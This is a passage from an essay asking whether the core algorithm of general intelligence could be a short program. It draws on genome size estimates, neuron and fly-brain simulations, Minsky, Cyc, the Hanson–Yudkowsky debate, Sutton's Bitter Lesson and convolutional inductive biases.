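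Dean and colleagues list candidate algorithms for the sensory areas, and a simple version of each takes perhaps a few dozen lines. But these algorithms reproduce only the early processing of sights, sounds and touch. Dean and colleagues thought planning would require more sophisticated inference, though they allowed that the sensory areas might already be capable of it. Nobody has written down an algorithm that explains how the cortex learns to see, speak and plan. A short program that learned all three would support thesis 2, but it would support thesis 3 only if the cortex learned in the same way.

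## How much biological detail can be left out

A neuron is a living cell with thousands of connections, its own DNA and a changing mixture of chemical signals. A program of a few thousand lines is too short to describe all of that, so the compact view also requires that most of the brain's biological detail be incidental to general intelligence. A detail is incidental if a designer could remove it, or replace it with something simpler, and still have a generally intelligent system. The option of replacement is important because a brain can depend on things a computer doesn't need, such as a blood supply, without which the brain stops thinking within seconds.

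For the core algorithm to fit in a few thousand lines, almost all of the biological detail has to be left out. The genome has room for roughly 39 MB of instructions for the brain, while a compressed 5,000-line program takes up 50 KB. If each byte of those instructions corresponded to a byte of code, 99.87 per cent of them would have to be incidental to the algorithm. If only 90 per cent were, the rest would still come to 390,000 lines. The share that has to be incidental is smaller if a long stretch of DNA often does the same job as a short piece of code.

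### Four reasons a detail might be incidental

| Why the detail is incidental | Example | What an artificial system could have instead |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps cells alive | The enzymes that supply a neuron with energy | A power supply |
| It does in chemistry what code does directly | The cells that set a rhythm in a lobster's stomach | A timer |
| It serves one narrow function | The order in which muscles contract in vomiting | Nothing |
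| It is learned content | The strength of one particular synapse | Training |

The lobster example comes from Byrnes's *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. A cluster of about thirty neurons produces the rhythm. Researchers have long had a map of the connections between them, but decades of recording and modelling haven't fully explained how the cluster works. Its function is simple, however, and Byrnes says he could write a rhythmic oscillation in one line of Python.

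Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* compares some of what the genome specifies to what programmers call business logic, meaning code that carries out specific practical requirements, such as which form a company in Texas must attach to its tax return. The genome has to specify vomiting, goosebumps in response to cold, and reduced fertility during starvation. Byrnes places most of this in the brainstem and hypothalamus. A few of the innate signals from these areas, such as a drive to explore, may be necessary for general intelligence.

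One structure can belong to several rows of the table, because evolution uses whatever physical effects are available. In 1996, the engineer Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates on a programmable chip. The circuit worked, but it relied partly on electrical side effects rather than on digital logic alone, and it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical. Byrnes thinks neurons probably have dozens of such side effects, and he expects that evolution has occasionally used them. A complete account of a brain circuit might therefore have to include the mechanical tension in a cell membrane, even if the circuit's job is easy to state.

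Byrnes thinks anything useful in the cortex must have an intelligible explanation, because it has to help the cortex search better or predict more accurately. He is much less confident that instincts do, since an inherited reaction could help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others, with no tidy reason for its exact form. But even in the cortex, a mechanism could have a clear purpose and still have no short description. The weights of a trained image classifier serve to recognise images, yet nobody can replace them with a page of readable code. If evolution tuned the cortex's learning rule in a similar way, the rule could also be long and irregular.

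### The argument from birds and aeroplanes

People often cite the brain's complexity as a reason to expect that human-level AI will be hard to build. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, replies that evolution produces intricate designs whether or not a simple one would work. Suppose a simple neural network would be enough, provided it was ten times the size of a human brain and trained for ten times as long. Kokotajlo gives five reasons why the brain would still look exactly as it does:

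- Evolved things are usually hard to understand, even when simple machines can do a similar job. When the first aeroplanes flew, people still lacked basic knowledge of how birds fly.
- A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth even more difficult, so mechanisms that save neurons are worth having.
- An animal with a childhood ten times longer would probably die before it could reproduce, so instincts that save learning time are worth having too.
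- Evolution already tries out millions of individuals over millions of generations, so finding these mechanisms costs almost nothing extra.
- A very capable learner with no instincts might not bother to reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore control what an animal wants instead of making it more intelligent.

Suppose the brain would certainly be intricate if intelligence required intricacy, and would have a 95 per cent chance of being intricate if it didn't. Someone who started with even odds that intelligence requires intricacy would move only to 51 per cent after learning that the brain is intricate. The brain's intricacy therefore gives little reason to doubt that a simple design exists, though this argument does not show that one does.

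Kokotajlo looked to the history of flight for evidence that simple designs can work. He guessed that the main obstacle had been engines' power-to-weight ratio before having an assistant collect the figures. Powered flight began at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and the Wright brothers' engine was close to it. He concluded that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. He called this weak evidence about AI because it is only one case, and he wanted someone to study other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

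By Kokotajlo's standard, someone who objects that AI lacks a feature of the brain must also show that AI needs the feature and that engineers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. He thinks someone could make a good case for sample efficiency, for example, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. An AI that learned slowly might run a call centre, for which there is plenty of data, but by the time it had learned to run a company, the business world might have changed. Kokotajlo was not convinced by this argument, partly because somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes would have to be as energy-efficient as birds.

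This reasoning supports thesis 2 (a short program suffices with practical resources) much more than thesis 3 (the brain's own core algorithm is short). If evolution added mechanisms to save neurons, energy and learning time, the brain's algorithm may well be long, even though a shorter, less efficient one would work.

### What would make thought different from flight

The analogy relies on brute force making up for crude design. A powerful enough engine can lift a badly shaped aircraft, and more computing can likewise make up for a missing mechanism if learning without it takes ten times as much computation. But in a blind search like Levin's, each missing bit doubles the computation needed, so the analogy would fail if the brain's inherited details save an exponential amount of search.

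Even for flight, more power couldn't replace every insight. Kokotajlo imagined a craft with rotors at the tips and a low centre of gravity to show how simple a design could be if its engines were very strong. He later conceded that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft stable. Somebody still has to work out how to control it, although the solution may be short.

Flight is also a narrower goal than general intelligence. People wanted only one of a bird's abilities, so it doesn't matter that an aeroplane can't land on a twig, find its own food or heal a broken wing. General intelligence covers a very wide range of tasks, so a missing detail could matter in more ways. How serious this is depends on whether different abilities need different mechanisms, which is the point in dispute.

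Evolution produced flight at least four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, but human-level intelligence only once. This suggests that intelligence is harder to achieve, although crows and apes evolved similar problem-solving abilities with differently structured brains. Some inventions with a natural model have also proved harder to build than aeroplanes. The sun releases energy through nuclear fusion, and physicists have known for decades what temperature, density and confinement a reactor needs, but they have struggled to achieve all three at once in a practical power plant.

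### How much one neuron does

The units in most artificial neural networks multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and apply a simple function to the total. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) measured how far a real neuron departs from this by training networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron from the touch area of a rat's cortex.

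1. They sent random signals to the model neuron's synapses and recorded its voltage and when it fired, to the nearest millisecond.
2. They gave the same signals to an artificial network and trained it to predict the neuron's output.
3. They tried networks of different sizes and designs until one predicted well.

They first tested the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simplification that adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it almost perfectly. For the pyramidal neuron, they needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and another in which it did not, this network would rate the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1 per cent of the time.

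The journal version, published in 2021, gives a range of five to eight layers and attributes this depth mainly to NMDA receptors. These receptors sit in the synapses and let in more current when the surrounding voltage is already high, so neighbouring synapses affect one another. When the researchers removed them from the model, one hidden layer was enough. Human neurons seem to be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks imitate them less accurately than rat neurons at every depth tested, because human neurons have larger, more complex branches and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

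Seven layers sounds like a serious problem for the compact view, but it measures how many simple units it takes to imitate a neuron, not how many bits it takes to describe one. A widely used formula for the effect of voltage V, in millivolts, on an NMDA receptor is

g(V) = 1 / (1 + 0.28 · [Mg] · e^(−0.062·V)),

where g is the fraction of the full current-carrying capacity and [Mg] is the concentration of magnesium outside the cell. At a typical concentration of 1 millimole per litre, g is about 4 per cent at −70 millivolts, a common resting voltage, and about 51 per cent at −20. This single line of code accounts for most of the extra layers. If general intelligence did need such neurons, the result would be a far larger bill for computing power and a slightly longer program.

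The core algorithm may not need the biological details of real neurons. In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, Moldwin and Segev (2020) trained a detailed model of a cortical neuron to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two classes. It did about as well as a perceptron, one of the simplest artificial neurons. So a real neuron can be very hard to imitate without being much better at a given task. Antikythera's *Ourselves* also points out that mathematicians have proved that large enough networks of simple units can approximate networks of complex ones, though the proof doesn't guarantee that the larger network will be small enough to be practical.

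The branches that receive a neuron's signals, called dendrites, may matter more for learning. A network with many layers learns only if each connection changes in a way that improves the final output, and it is unclear how a neuron could get the information it needs for this. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, 2017) showed that separate compartments could help. In its model, each neuron receives sensory signals in one compartment and feedback from higher layers in another, which lets the layers coordinate their changes. The network classified images better than a single-layer network did. Software gets the same coordination from backpropagation, a method that calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, so on this account a few lines of code can do the job of the compartments.

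Neuromodulators are chemicals that spread widely through the brain and change how its circuits behave over seconds or minutes. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the neurobiologist Mac Shine says of them, "You would have no idea where to put that in a neural network." But Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a laboratory at Newcastle University, is already translating such features into software. His team found that artificial networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates, and has proposed that neuromodulator-like signals would help a network learn continuously. These results suggest that some biological detail is useful and that a useful detail can take little code. Giving each neuron its own rate, for example, takes one extra variable and a rule for setting it.

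Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, also influence computation. In the brain's internal clock, for example, glial cells called astrocytes switch genes on and off in a daily rhythm that affects when an animal is active. Byrnes expects removing the glia from a brain would disrupt many of its computations, but he guesses that evolution would have produced similar circuits if glia had never existed. He admits he knows almost nothing about these cells.

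### Flies and worms on a computer

Simulating a whole nervous system tests this more directly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated a fruit fly's brain from a map of its roughly 140,000 neurons. They used integrate-and-fire neurons with identical settings, so the neurons differed only in their connections and in whether they excited or inhibited other cells. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes how the team sent artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread through the map. The simulated neurons' firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and one of grooming. About nine in ten of the predictions the researchers checked against experiments were correct.

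The model had no neuromodulators, and most of its neurons fired only when they received a signal, whereas real neurons often fire without any obvious input. It did not reproduce flight, song, courtship or learning. So it shows that very simple neurons are enough for some fixed reactions when the wiring is right, but not whether they are enough for learning.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used training to fill in what the map doesn't show. They simulated about 46,000 simple neurons of the fly's visual system, wired them according to the map, and trained the network to detect motion in videos. Neurons of the same type shared their settings, so training adjusted only 734 numbers. At 16 bits each, those take up about as much space as 150 lines of code, not counting the wiring. The trained network's neurons responded to moving patterns much as real ones do, in agreement with 26 earlier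 studies. But repeated training runs produced different solutions, and some predicted the real neurons' responses badly.

Later work suggests this problem will be common. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied pairs of artificial networks with identical wiring but different neuron settings. Training one network to do the same task as the other was often not enough to make their internal activity match. Adding recordings from a small share of the neurons usually made it match, so much less information seems to be missing than the number of neurons implies.

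In 1986, biologists published a map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* and their connections, but nobody has reproduced the worm's full behaviour from it. The map doesn't show how strong the connections are or how each neuron responds. Researchers could estimate both from recordings, but a crawling worm swings its head and twists its body so much that, according to Schons, the best recordings cover less than a third of its neurons, compared with about half in worms held still. Some neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals that travel outside the synapses, so the map leaves out part of the network.

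A more recent simulation puts the worm's nervous system in a virtual body and reproduces basic crawling, but its connections are fixed and it can't learn. Different goals partly explain the contrast with the fly. The fly researchers tried to reproduce a few reactions, while critics of the worm simulations want the whole animal reproduced.

Size does not make up for missing wiring data either. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 GPUs. They estimated the connections from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and reduced the number of synapses per neuron to about 600, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of normal speed. It does not show whether simple neurons can support intelligence, because a failure to think could be due to the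 inaccurate wiring alone.

### Copying a brain and building an intelligent system

Failed simulations count against the compact view only if building an intelligent system requires copying an existing brain. A copy of a particular person has to preserve that person's memories, habits and reactions. A new learner can acquire different ones. Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, lists biological details that a faithful copy might need:

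- Animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill hours after they ate it. Neurons in the taste cortex seem to bridge the gap with chemical changes that last three to eight hours, so a model that considers only the last few seconds would miss them.
- Some synapses in the thalamus join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals through its dendrites, which normally receive them.
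- Many receptors start chains of chemical reactions that can change almost anything about a neuron, including how it learns and which genes it uses.

Researchers spent decades working out how certain neurons in the hypothalamus release the hormone oxytocin in pulses while a mother suckles her young. Their 2008 model includes two chemicals the cells release from their dendrites. A programmer who only wanted the pulses could write "release oxytocin every few minutes during suckling" and ignore the rest.

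The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about copying the brain. He argues that the brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the parts that carry signals should be fairly isolated from the rest of the cell's chemistry. Artificial ears work on this principle. If he is right, even a copy could leave out much of the chemistry. On Byrnes's view, the chemistry matters to a copy, though general intelligence may not depend on it.

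The two projects also differ in how their builders find and fix mistakes. If a simulated brain behaves oddly, researchers may not know which of thousands of omitted details is responsible. Someone building a learner can test whether it learns languages or solves new problems, and can fix a failure by any method that works. Byrnes therefore concludes that the main principles of human intelligence may be easier to understand than the nervous system of a tiny worm. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities to aim for, whereas any feature of a worm's neuron might be an accident or help the worm in a situation that comes up once in five generations.

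Byrnes estimates that the brain has at most hundreds or low thousands of distinct functional parts, because the same 20,000 or so genes have to build the entire body. At 50 lines each, a thousand parts would take 50,000 lines, which is more than fits comfortably within Carmack's figure of tens of thousands. The compact view can therefore be right only if most of these parts serve the body or a narrow instinct.

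### Removing details one at a time

In principle, engineers could test the claim by building a learner with many biological features, removing one, and measuring what it can still learn. They would have to retrain the reduced version from scratch, because removing a part from a finished system can break it even if a system that never had the part would have worked. For the same reason, losing an ability after brain damage is poor evidence that the damaged tissue was necessary. Cases where damage spares intelligence are more informative, such as that of a patient known as SM, who has no working amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is important for fear, but is still generally intelligent.

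The engineers would also have to let the reduced version compensate with more neurons, data or computing power, and record how much it needed. For thesis 2, a feature that reduces those requirements by a factor of three is incidental, but one that reduces them by a factor of a trillion is not. The test must also cover a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, since a feature could make no difference to recognising images and still be essential for planning.

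Features can also substitute for one another. If either of two mechanisms is enough to keep old memories from being overwritten, removing each one separately would make both look unnecessary. Testing every combination of 20 features would take 2^20 (about a million) training runs, so researchers would have to choose the combinations most likely to matter.

Nobody has a generally intelligent model of the brain from which to remove details. Researchers working on artificial networks therefore mostly start with very simple units and add a feature when something fails. Ramaswamy's experiments take this approach, and he told Quanta Magazine that the aim is to find a "sweet spot" where added detail is worth the extra computation. A few dozen such additions would fit easily in a short program. The compact view would become less plausible if the list kept growing because each new kind of task required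 its own mechanism.

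## The view that intelligence is many mechanisms and much knowledge

Marvin Minsky expected the list of mechanisms to be long. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large collection of simple processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder activates other agents to start the tower, add blocks and stop. Adding a block takes further agents that find one, grasp it and put it in place. Agents for eating and sleeping compete with Builder for control of the child. Minsky concluded that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle".

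*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* presents the evidence for this view. People in all cultures share some specific behaviours, including music, dance, a taboo on incest between mother and son, swear words, pronouns and verbs. Many abilities also depend on particular brain areas, which are in similar places in everyone. Minsky argued in 1994 that everyday words such as "understanding" refer to complex assemblies of machinery.

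Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that we should expect evolution to produce many specialized mechanisms, because natural selection keeps whatever solves the problem at hand and has no particular tendency to produce simple, general designs. Their best-known evidence is a puzzle in which people choose which of four two-sided cards to turn over to test a rule. When the rule is that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, usually fewer than a quarter choose correctly. When the rule is that nobody under the legal age may drink beer, around three quarters do, although the logic is the same. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a special mechanism for catching cheats. Other psychologists think the second rule is simply more familiar, or that people interpret it differently. In any case, a system without such a mechanism could still be generally intelligent.

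Nielsen replies that different parts of the brain may share common principles, as in his example of gravity, and that nobody has argued convincingly against this. But physicists found the law of gravity, while the best evidence of a shared principle in the brain still comes from the sensory cortex of the rewired ferrets.

### Parts that every task needs

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, put forward a version of the many-mechanisms view that is harder to answer. He called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", but many of the parts he had in mind do internal jobs that every skill relies on. He compared them to the heart, which supplies oxygen to the whole body rather than serving a single skill such as hunting, so a person without one dies. He described five levels of organisation: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

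Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple process would explain all of intelligence. He thought researchers kept reusing search trees and neural networks because these tools work alone, without other machinery already in place. Such a tool can be trained on many problems without being generally intelligent. He also warned against leaving out parts of the human design that look unnecessary. Face recognition, for example, seems specific to humans, but patients who lose it tend to lose other kinds of fine visual expertise too, so the same machinery may support both.

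Byrnes's main argument against specialised mechanisms is that people can learn rocket engineering. Our ancestors never did anything like it, so evolution can't have prepared the brain for it specifically. Rocket engineering resembles making tools or tracking animals only in very general ways: patterns tend to recur, things are often made of other things, and patterns are usually confined to a particular place and time. If the brain's learning algorithm assumes little more than this, Byrnes can't see how it could be impossibly intricate.

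Yudkowsky himself now makes a similar argument. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, points out that more or less the same genes let people chip handaxes and build nuclear reactors, whereas bees can build hives but not dams. If people had needed a special brain area to build reactors, that would be a reason to suspect that every task has its own principles.

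These arguments are convincing against a separate mechanism for each subject, but they don't rule out complex parts that, like the heart, serve every activity. An engineer designing a rocket has to hold several facts in mind, divide the job into smaller ones, search for a plan, and work out which of a hundred earlier decisions caused an explosion. None of these abilities is specific to rockets, and each could need its own intricate machinery. Also, although "things are made of parts" is a short sentence, a program that finds the parts of an engine in a photograph is much longer.

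The disagreement is then about how many parts there are and how long each one is. At 50 lines each, 300 parts would take 15,000 lines, which is within Carmack's forecast. So someone could agree with Minsky that intelligence has hundreds of different parts and still expect that one person could write them all. The two views conflict only if there are thousands of parts, if many of them are long, or if each new kind of task needs another part.

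### How Yudkowsky's view changed

Yudkowsky's 2011 guess of a thousand deep insights would come to 50,000 lines at the same rate. DeepMind later built AlphaGo Zero, which used a single network with no handcrafted features and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and had learned partly from human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky stressed that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human knowledge of Go and become stronger. He admitted that he wouldn't have predicted this, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did".

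He went further in a September 2021 discussion published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He wrote that he had been very unpleasantly surprised by "how little architectural complexity is required to start producing generalizing systems" and by how quickly such systems improve with more computing power. He could now imagine engineers reaching human level or beyond just by enlarging a system, without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary.

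His change of mind carries some weight because it went against what he had published and what he hoped for. But a system that has started to generalise may still lack parts that general intelligence needs, so the 2021 remark doesn't strictly contradict the 2002 paper. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* also allows that there may be no short, complete description of how ChatGPT works, since the machinery for one behaviour could span a thousand places in the network. It denies only that intelligence has to be messy. So Yudkowsky expects there are principles to find, but he hasn't said they would fit in a few thousand lines.

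### Writing down a million facts

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum thought that the main ingredient of intelligence was knowledge. Feigenbaum had helped build Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, show how each source of knowledge reduced the number of structures it had to consider for one compound, C20H43N:

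| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance | 1 |

Getting the same speed-up from hardware would have taken about 43 million processors. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that a program performs well mainly because of what it knows about its subject. They thought basic competence at a narrow task often required only 50 to 1,000 rules.

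Programs given knowledge of only one subject failed outside it. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. Understanding ordinary language also takes a great deal of general knowledge. A reader has to know the sizes of boxes and pens to see that "pen" means an enclosure in "The box is in the pen" but a writing tool in "The ink is in the pen."

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the reasoning procedure could be simple. Their "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis was that no sophisticated, undiscovered control structure was necessary. The medical program Mycin, for example, simply worked backwards from possible conclusions through every relevant rule. On this point, Lenat and Feigenbaum were closer to the compact view than Minsky was.

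They disagreed with it about where the knowledge would come from. They argued that a system with little knowledge learns slowly, so people would have to write a large "seed" of knowledge by hand before it could learn quickly. Lenat had concluded this from his own experiments. His program AM applied a few hundred rules of thumb to 100 simple mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko ran for thousands of hours in several fields. Both made surprising discoveries and then stalled, which Lenat attributed to their having too little knowledge.

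This seed would count towards the length of the core algorithm, because somebody has to write it before the system can learn well. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that it would need just under a million frames, or structured entries. One of their estimates came from Minsky, who supposed that people store four long-term memories an hour until adulthood, or 800,000 over roughly 200,000 hours. Even at one line per frame, a million frames would be 200 times as long as a 5,000-line program.

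Lenat had already started writing the seed in 1984, in a project called Cyc. The 1987 forecast was that it would take about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. After that, Cyc would learn by reading, and eventually by doing its own research. According to Lenat's article *CYC* (1995), the team had by then put in 100 person-years and written about a million axioms by hand. Yuxi Liu, in *Cyc* (2025), puts the totals after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, which is ten times the labour forecast and four times the money. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had become generally intelligent.

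In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Gary Marcus judged Cyc neither a success nor a failure. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus proposed combining Cyc's step-by-step reasoning with language models, whose answers they considered plausible but unreliable. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc may have had little influence because it was a closed system.

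Cyc's history is good evidence against writing down common sense by hand, but much weaker evidence against the idea that intelligence requires a great deal of knowledge, because Cyc may have had the wrong facts or stored them in an unsuitable form. Language models handle sentences like the one about the box and the pen, but they learned to from enormous amounts of text.

Babies are the obvious counterexample to the claim that a learner must start with a large seed. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that evolution had prepared the brain well, and that nobody knew exactly what a baby starts with. But the genome limits how much a baby can start with. At 80 bits per rule, Cyc's 30 million rules would take up 300 MB, nearly eight times the 39 MB available for the brain, so a copy of Cyc could not be inborn. The seed of a million entries that Lenat originally planned would need 10 MB, which would fit.

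### Hanson on content and architecture

Robin Hanson used Lenat's conclusion in a long argument with Yudkowsky, which began in 2008 and fills most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about whether one team could build an AI that suddenly overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought so, because a few insights into the architecture of thought might be extremely powerful. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, Hanson gave several reasons to think such insights are rare:

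- Most of the value of innovation in general comes from many small improvements.
- Experienced AI researchers report that "new" architectures nearly always rearrange old ones.
- AI usually advances when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.
- Lenat, whose Eurisko Yudkowsky admired, had decided that the main obstacle was content.

Yudkowsky attributed the human lead over chimpanzees to a better brain architecture, while Hanson attributed it to culture. In Hanson's account, culture brings little benefit until a species can pass on enough of it, and language took our ancestors past that point. A person who learns rocket engineering depends on this inherited knowledge, since nobody could work it all out alone.

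Hanson expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources". The compact view allows both to be enormous, so the two views conflict only if people have to write much of the content themselves or build many special-purpose components.

Hanson expected complicated systems. When Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero against him, Hanson replied that it was one more simple, general tool, like sorting or linear regression. Programmers have many such tools but still solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways. He thought the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems that are both capable and broad, such as the human brain. His reply is fair for Go, where the rules are fixed and a program can generate as much practice as it needs.

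A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, agrees with Hanson about human content. The most useful AI systems at the time relied heavily on imitating human experts, and game-playing programs were the exception. But the systems learned that content from existing human writing, without anyone entering it as rules. Lenat had thought this impossible without the handwritten seed.

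### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error in machines, argued that such cases follow a pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but progress then slows and a more general method that uses growing computing power overtakes it. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton singled out search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows.

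Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued the opposite. In a search that grows exponentially, they wrote, faster or more parallel hardware saves only a constant factor, while knowledge can reduce the exponent. This is true of blind search, but a learning system uses computing power to acquire knowledge that can then reduce its later searches. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned from its own games which moves were worth examining. Lenat and Feigenbaum included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of idle wishes, but Sutton's examples suggest that building bigger networks was a better idea than they thought.

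Sutton credits Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion to massive search, but Deep Blue also used human chess knowledge. Its hardware checked each position for about 8,000 features that its designers had chosen. It took another two decades for a program to learn to judge positions for itself and play better.

Sutton also agrees with Minsky about the contents of minds, which he calls "tremendously, irredeemably complex." He wants programmers to build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. His lesson is therefore about where a system's knowledge should come from, and he doesn't say how many methods a general learner needs or how much code they would take. A system that learns every fact for itself could still need separate mechanisms for memory, planning and attention.

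### Does "general intelligence" name anything?

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the question of how to build general intelligence because he considers the concept meaningless. He defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win would be stupid for a team trying to lose, and it might not work under different rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that we will see "better and better gadgets" but never a "wonder algorithm" that covers them all.

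The conclusion doesn't follow, because one procedure can take the goal and the environment as inputs. Pinker also wrote that no logician had ever described what general intelligence would ideally consist of. Hutter had done so with AIXI, but AIXI can't run on a computer, so Pinker could still be right that nothing practical is equally general.

Aaronson replied with a thought experiment about an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Almost anyone would call that superintelligent, with or without a definition. Pinker answered that Einstein was not brilliant in many areas, such as world politics, and that a thousandfold speed-up hardly matters in an exponentially large space of theories. Aaronson pointed out that his AI would already have Einstein's talent for finding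 shortcuts through that space. This is a good defence of the idea of superintelligence, but it doesn't support the compact view, because Aaronson's AI could work by simulating Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and so might be as complicated as a brain.

In the sequel, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, they discussed IQ. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a number called *g*. Pinker accepts *g* but compares it to an overall rating for cars. Cars with powerful engines may tend to have better sound systems, but that correlation doesn't explain how an engine works. Hanson similarly thought the correlations between test scores might come from brain chemistry, or from clever people marrying each other.

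Yudkowsky's 2002 paper gives a deeper reason to ignore IQ on this question. If an eye needed five genes and only a fifth of people had each one, just one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, so differences between people reveal little about how much machinery they share.

At the opposite extreme from Pinker, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that general intelligence is a single property that a system either has or lacks. Its model is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Turing-completeness takes surprisingly little machinery, and a person with pen and paper has it. But a bare-bones Lisp interpreter has it too and learns nothing, because finding the right program is much harder than being able to run any program.

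Pinker wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. People now use its successors for all three, often the same model for each. This counts against Pinker's expectation of separate gadgets, although a single trained network could contain thousands of learned mechanisms.

The general-purpose computer works on a simple basic principle, yet people use it to play music, read books, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who might reasonably have asked why anyone would expect one machine to do such different things. Programmers had to write separate software for these tasks, though, and together such programs run to many millions of lines. A generally intelligent system with only a few thousand lines of code would have to learn the equivalent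 of all that software for itself.

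## Built-in assumptions, drives and reward signals

A learner that has to acquire so much for itself needs something to start from. Some researchers take a position between Carmack's and Minsky's. They think the brain's learning rule may be short, but that evolution had to supply a great deal along with it, and that anyone building an artificial learner may have to do the same. The extra material could be any of three things:

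- An inductive bias makes a learner favour some patterns over others but contains no particular facts.
- Innate knowledge is information or skill that works before any learning, such as a foal's ability to stand.
- An innate reward signal, which comes from the genome or from a programmer, marks what happens to the learner as good or bad. Pain is one example, and the result of a game is another.

Built-in assumptions, drives and reward signals can overlap. If a newborn has an inborn face detector and enjoys looking at faces, the detector is both a piece of knowledge and part of a reward signal.

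### A strong assumption in a few lines

Image classifiers show how short an inductive bias can be. Take a grey image of 100 × 100 pixels and a network layer that turns it into another grid of 100 × 100 numbers. In a fully connected layer, each output y_i depends on every pixel x_j:

y_i = Σ_j w_ij · x_j

With 10,000 outputs and 10,000 pixels, the layer has 100 million weights to learn. A convolutional layer computes the output at row r and column c from the 3 × 3 patch of pixels around that position, and uses the same nine weights everywhere:

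y_(r,c) = Σ_a Σ_b w_(a,b) · x_(r+a, c+b), with a and b each running from −1 to 1

This combines two assumptions about images. Ignoring the edges, they reduce the number of weights as follows:

| Assumption | Weights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000,000 | |
| Nearby pixels belong together | 90,000 | 1,111-fold |
| A pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere | 9 | a further 10,000-fold |

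The total reduction is about 11 million-fold. In plain Python, the convolutional version takes at most five more lines (400 bits) than the fully connected one.

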